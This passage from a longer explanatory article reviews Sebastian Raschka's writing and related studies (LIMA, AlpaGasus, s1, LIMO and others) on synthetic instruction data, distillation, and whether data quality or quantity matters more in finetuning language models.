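Raschka's main caveat was that creating the pairs might be expensive for a large corpus, although other projects could reuse them. As a rough estimate, a model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and about six for each token it trains on. Reading 40 million texts of around 500 tokens and writing 10 billion tokens of pairs would therefore take the synthesizer at least 4 × 10²⁰ operations. Training the 500-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁰, so at this size, preparing the data takes more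 computation than the training it is meant to improve. Preparation would be a smaller share of the total for a larger model trained on the same data, or if many models shared the data.

### Distillation and Raschka's later advice

Training on another model's output has since become routine. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes distillation as widely used to finish that year's frontier models. *Lecture 7* of the online textbook RLHF Book says synthetic data has replaced or expanded much of the training that follows pretraining.

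Raschka has written about distillation mainly in connection with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. In an Ahead of AI article on the subject, he explained how the Chinese company DeepSeek finetuned smaller Llama and Qwen models on data from its 671-billion-parameter model R1. In *Build a Reasoning Model From Scratch Is Out* (2026), he names distillation as one of the three main subjects of his second from-scratch book.

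The book's chapter *Distilling reasoning models for efficient reasoning* describes two forms of distillation. In soft distillation, the smaller model learns to match the larger one's probabilities for every possible next token. In hard distillation, it trains only on text the larger model wrote, which Raschka calls "just supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data". He uses the hard form, partly because companies that sell access to their models generally don't reveal the full probabilities. He also warns that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service may restrict training on their models' output.

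For this chapter, unlike for Magpie, he trained a model on the data. He had R1 solve 12,000 maths problems for about $50, or roughly $4 per thousand examples, nearly four times the price of Magpie-Pro. He then finetuned a Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion parameters on the reasoning and answers in about three hours. Here he used instruction masking.

The maths problems came from an existing dataset with known answers, so Raschka could check his training data, and he found that R1 had got 90.6 percent of the problems right. He can also test the finetuned model on 500 separate problems, where the base model scored 15.2 percent, without anyone having to judge its style. Magpie's data can't be checked this way because a model makes up both the questions and the answers.

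Good questions can also be harder to obtain than answers. The researcher Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that collecting the prompts is now often the hardest part.

In a guide to building instruction datasets, written after the Magpie notebook, Raschka recommends starting with a small seed set from real tasks, which a person can inspect line by line and a language model can then help expand. This approach is closer to Self-Instruct than to Magpie, with more human checking. He looks for factual errors, ignored constraints, broken formatting and answers that merely restate the prompt, and he removes near-duplicates before training. He also keeps all examples from the same source or prompt template together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise a model's paraphrase of a training question can end up in the test set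 and inflate the results.

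## Does the quality of the data matter more than its quantity?

In September 2023, Raschka concluded from the LIMA study that "quality trumps quantity" in instruction finetuning. Magpie used only a fraction of its model-generated pairs for training, so more data was not the main goal there either. Raschka later qualified his claim, and the evidence supports only a narrower one.

### The evidence from 2023

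In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) started from a hypothesis close to Raschka's rule of thumb, that finetuning mostly teaches a model style and format. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, wrote 200 themselves and edited 50 from an existing dataset. The questions varied widely, but the answers were uniform in style. They finetuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on these 1,000 examples and, for comparison, a separate copy on Alpaca's 52,000.

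Crowd workers compared the models' answers to 300 test questions. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43 percent of cases against GPT-4, 46 percent against Anthropic's Claude, 58 percent against Google's Bard and 65 percent against OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the model trained on Alpaca, by a wider margin than they preferred it to text-davinci-003.

Raschka's summary of this result is partly wrong. In *LLM Tuning & Dataset Perspectives*, published in June, Raschka (2023) treated ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-003 as one model. In September, he wrote that LIMA had outperformed ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 on selected benchmarks. People often count text-davinci-003 as GPT-3.5, but it isn't ChatGPT, which Zhou and colleagues used only as a grader. The result also comes from human preferences, not benchmarks.

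He did notice that LIMA wasn't compared with the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model finetuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's rankings of answers. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF, but from a different base model, so LIMA's lead over it can't show that 1,000 good examples work better than RLHF.

The comparison with Alpaca is cleaner because LIMA and Alpaca both started from the same LLaMA model. Raschka inferred that the difference must come from the quality of the data. However, Zhou and colleagues wrote 230 of the 300 test questions themselves. They had one group write these questions and another write the training examples, but they acknowledge that the two groups had significant contact, so the test may have suited LIMA's data better than Alpaca's.

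Smaller experiments with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model support the conclusion more directly. ChatGPT graded the model's answers from 1 to 6. The model scored half a point lower when trained on 2,000 unfiltered Stack Exchange examples than on 2,000 filtered ones, and using up to 16 times as many filtered examples did not improve the score.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, improved on Alpaca by removing most of its training data. ChatGPT scored the accuracy of all 52,002 pairs from 0 to 5, and the researchers kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. GPT-4 judged the model trained on the filtered data to be better than Alpaca on four test sets, at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. Three people also compared the larger models on 160 questions, and the filtered version had 63 wins, 64 ties and 33 losses. A model trained on 9,000 randomly selected pairs did worse than the one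 trained on the filtered data, so the smaller size alone doesn't explain the gain.

But AlpaGasus also contains evidence that quantity matters. Models trained on 3,000 or 6,000 of the filtered pairs did worse than the model trained on all 9,229. On MMLU, an academic exam, models trained on the full Alpaca dataset scored about two points higher than those trained on the filtered data, at both model sizes. The models trained on filtered data led by less than a point on the other three benchmarks.

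### What counts as quality

A much simpler way of choosing examples can compete with both methods. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, took the 1,000 Alpaca pairs with the longest responses and finetuned Llama 2 7B on them. GPT-4 then compared the result with models trained on other data:

| Training data of the other model | Prefers longest 1,000 (%) | Tie (%) | Prefers other model (%) |
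|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 46.3 | 25.4 | 28.3 |
| The 1,000 Alpaca pairs that ChatGPT scored highest | 67.7 | 16.5 | 15.8 |
| All of Alpaca | 72.4 | 12.4 | 15.2 |

Most of these long examples had a ChatGPT score of 3.5, so the AlpaGasus filter would have removed them. Two methods that both improve on Alpaca select almost entirely different examples from its dataset, which makes it hard to say what "quality" means.

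Model judges may favour long answers. That can't explain the win over LIMA, whose model wrote answers of about the same length (212 tokens on average against 225), but it may partly explain the other two wins, where the losing models averaged 100 tokens or fewer. The win over LIMA also depends on the base model. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, GPT-4 chose the LIMA model's answers 44.3 percent of the time and the other model's 36.2 percent.

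The quantity of data also depends on how long the responses are. Responses average 531 tokens in LIMA and 51 in Alpaca, according to Zhao and colleagues. So although Alpaca has 52 times as many examples, it has only about five times as much response text.

### Raschka's own comparisons

Raschka tested the effect of the dataset himself, though only briefly. For the experiment diary he published with Lightning AI, he had finetuned Llama 2 7B on Alpaca with LoRA. He did not use Mistral 7B or phi-1.5 because people suspected their developers had trained them on benchmark questions. He tested the models on arithmetic, TruthfulQA (true and false answers to factual questions), a grammar test from BLiMP and the global facts part of MMLU.

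LoRA has a second setting besides the rank r, called alpha, which scales the learned change:

new weights = W + (alpha / r) × AB

The defaults were r = 8 and alpha = 16. Raschka got his best results with r = 256 and alpha = 512, with LoRA applied to all layers. Both settings multiply LoRA's change to the weights by 2, but the second trains 649 million parameters instead of 4 million. Ranks of 512 and above did worse. The diary also reports worse results for other alpha values at rank 256, although Raschka writes at one point in the November article that an alpha of 128 did even better.

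He then used r = 256 and alpha = 512 to train on LIMA, and reported "similar, if not better, performance" compared with Alpaca. He didn't publish the LIMA scores, so readers can't tell how close the two were or whether they differed on particular tests. The settings should have favoured Alpaca, since he had tuned them on it. But his tests all have fixed answers and don't measure how well a model writes long replies, which is what LIMA's curators were aiming for. The three runs he had found consistent used the default settings, so they don't show how much scores vary at r = 256.

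In an exercise in his book, Raschka finetuned GPT-2 medium on the original Alpaca data, using 44,201 training pairs instead of his usual 935. This took 196 minutes instead of less than two, and the average score was 48.16, against 50.32 for the baseline. The scores don't show which dataset is better, because he didn't test both models on the same questions. The 48.16 comes from 5,200 Alpaca questions, which he describes as more diverse and partly more challenging than the 110 in the chapter.

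### How often to repeat the data

Finetuning on a small dataset still requires choosing how many passes, or epochs, to make through it. In June 2023, Raschka wrote that in his experience 3 to 5 epochs were worthwhile, though he wanted to see a principled study. In October, he increased training on Alpaca from one epoch to two, and every score got worse, arithmetic most of all. He also saw a decline on LIMA, though he gave no scores, and suggested overfitting as the likely cause.

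Yet Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA for 15 epochs and chose their final model by hand from between the fifth and the tenth. Much of this apparent conflict disappears if one counts updates to the weights instead of epochs:

| Training run | Examples per update | Epochs | Updates (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Llama 2 on Alpaca | 128 | 1 | 390 |
| Zhou and colleagues, LIMA | 32 | 5 to 10 | 160 to 310 |
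| Raschka, GPT-2 in Chapter 7 | 8 | 2 | 230 |

The comparison is rough because the runs use different learning rates and only the first uses LoRA. But it suggests that the number of epochs is hard to interpret without the dataset size and batch size.

Zhou and colleagues found that as LIMA's training went on, its predictions of unseen Stack Exchange text got worse while ChatGPT's grades for its answers got better. When the goal is good written answers, a rising validation loss, the usual sign of overfitting, may therefore be a poor reason to stop training.

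One of Raschka's readers finetuned a Mistral model to write medical impressions from findings. Five epochs on 1,000 examples gave much better results than one epoch on 5,000, which is the same amount of training. Raschka replied that the number of epochs was "still an open problem". He recommended saving the model after each epoch and testing every version. This advice is more useful than either of his earlier rules.

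### Coverage

Raschka concluded from the fall in arithmetic scores after training on Alpaca that a dataset should include examples of every task one cares about. Coverage is separate from quality, because a dataset of only excellent answers can still omit a task.

His runs don't test the advice, since he didn't add arithmetic examples to Alpaca and train again. They also show that coverage wasn't the only cause, since both QLoRA and the rank-256 settings improved arithmetic with the same data. Goat, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that Raschka had discussed in June, is better support for the advice. Its developers finetuned it specifically on arithmetic, and it beat GPT-4 at it. Other base models did much worse with the same data, which the developers attributed partly to the way LLaMA splits numbers into single digits.

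Other studies show that selection can easily harm coverage. The AlpaGasus filter kept only 85 of Alpaca's 718 coding examples, when it would have kept 127 at the dataset's average rate. Chen and colleagues blame this for the model's lack of improvement on coding questions. LIMA's 1,000 examples included no multi-turn conversations, and the model failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges in 6 out of 10 test conversations. Adding 30 dialogues raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2 to 76.1 percent.

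In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effect of the amount of data from that of its type. They finetuned MPT models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on LIMA and on two sets of 56,000 to 59,000 examples, most of them short questions and answers. GPT-4 rated the LIMA models' answers higher, though the questions came from LIMA's own test set. The models trained on the large sets did better on a collection of 34 standard benchmarks.

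A random sample of 1,000 to 5,000 examples from the large sets matched the full sets on those benchmarks, so neither size nor careful selection was needed. The large sets did well because their examples resembled the test. Combining 1,000 examples from LIMA with 1,000 from a large set gave good results on both kinds of test.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 examples of a single task. The task-specific data led to far better results on school maths and multi-step reasoning questions. However, GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model's maths answers, even though many of them were wrong. Raschka had warned about this problem with imitation models. The result also weakens the original case for LIMA, which depended on which answers people or GPT-4 preferred.

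### Filtering at a larger scale

By August 2024, Raschka's position had become more moderate. In *New LLM Pre-training and Post-training Paradigms*, he reviewed how Alibaba's Qwen 2, Apple's foundation models, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 were trained. He named dataset filtering as a notable trend and wrote that "more is better, but only if it meets certain quality standards".

Much of his evidence concerns pretraining. Alibaba improved its filters for web text and trained most Qwen 2 models on 7 trillion tokens because using 12 trillion brought no improvement. Meta also filtered heavily, but increased its pretraining data from 1.8 trillion tokens for Llama 2 to 15.6 trillion.

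For instruction finetuning, Apple said it put quality before quantity. But Alibaba finetuned Qwen 2 for two epochs on 500,000 examples, 500 times as many as LIMA has. All four companies then trained their models further on preferences between answers. Their practice supports filtering, but not the idea that a thousand examples are enough for a general-purpose product. Zhou and colleagues themselves cautioned that LIMA was less robust than commercial models.

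In *Noteworthy AI Research Papers of 2024 (Part Two)*, published in January 2025, Raschka wrote that studies of scale often neglect the quality of the data. He also described an attempt to reproduce OpenAI's o1 reasoning model with two sets of only 327 examples each. The set that included mistakes and backtracking produced much better results on a maths benchmark than the set that showed only correct steps. Since the sets were the same size, the difference came from what the examples demonstrated.

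### Small datasets for reasoning

Two studies from early 2025 applied LIMA's idea to difficult mathematics. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, had a Gemini model write out its reasoning on 59,000 questions, then selected 1,000 of them for quality, difficulty and variety. Finetuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these 1,000 examples raised its score on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, from 26.7 to 50.0 percent. Making the model think for longer raised the score to 56.7 percent.

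How the 1,000 examples were selected made a large difference. Choosing them at random, by length alone or by variety alone gave AIME scores around 30 percent lower on average, while training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain over the selected 1,000. Choosing by length had worked well for Alpaca but worked poorly here.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported 57.1 percent on AIME after training on 817 examples. They compare this with 6.5 percent for a model trained on about 100 times as much data, but that baseline is weak, since the model behind s1 scored 26.7 percent before its reasoning training. They limit their claim to models that have the necessary knowledge from pretraining.

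These results with small datasets relied on a lot of earlier work. Ye and colleagues chose their 817 problems from tens of millions, using other models to discard the easy ones. The s1 model had been through instruction finetuning before it was trained on the 1,000 examples. A version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples scored 72.6 percent on AIME, well above s1. DeepSeek used a different model to write its examples, so the amount of data may not explain the whole gap. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could close it.

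Quality in these datasets also does not simply mean correctness. An automatic grader judged only 53.6 percent of the s1 solutions correct, and the researchers kept the wrong ones because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) labels LIMO's data high quality and OpenThoughts data low quality, but a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had average scores 7 to 12 points higher when trained on the OpenThoughts data.

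*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) compared choosing examples carefully with using more of them. Models finetuned on random sets of 1,000 examples scored 28.4 percent on a group of hard problems. Choosing the 1,000 examples most similar to those problems raised the score by about 5 points, while doubling the number of examples raised it by 7. The selected set also had an unfair advantage, because it was chosen using the test questions.

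*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects*, a 2026 ICML paper, supports the opposite view. It concludes from a mathematical model that supervised finetuning works best with a small number of challenging examples, and that too many can weaken what a language model learned in pretraining. It also predicts that reinforcement learning, by contrast, keeps improving with more data if the tasks aren't too hard. The prediction about finetuning fits the lack of improvement in s1 between 1,000 and 59,000 examples, but is harder to reconcile with DeepSeek's result from 800,000.
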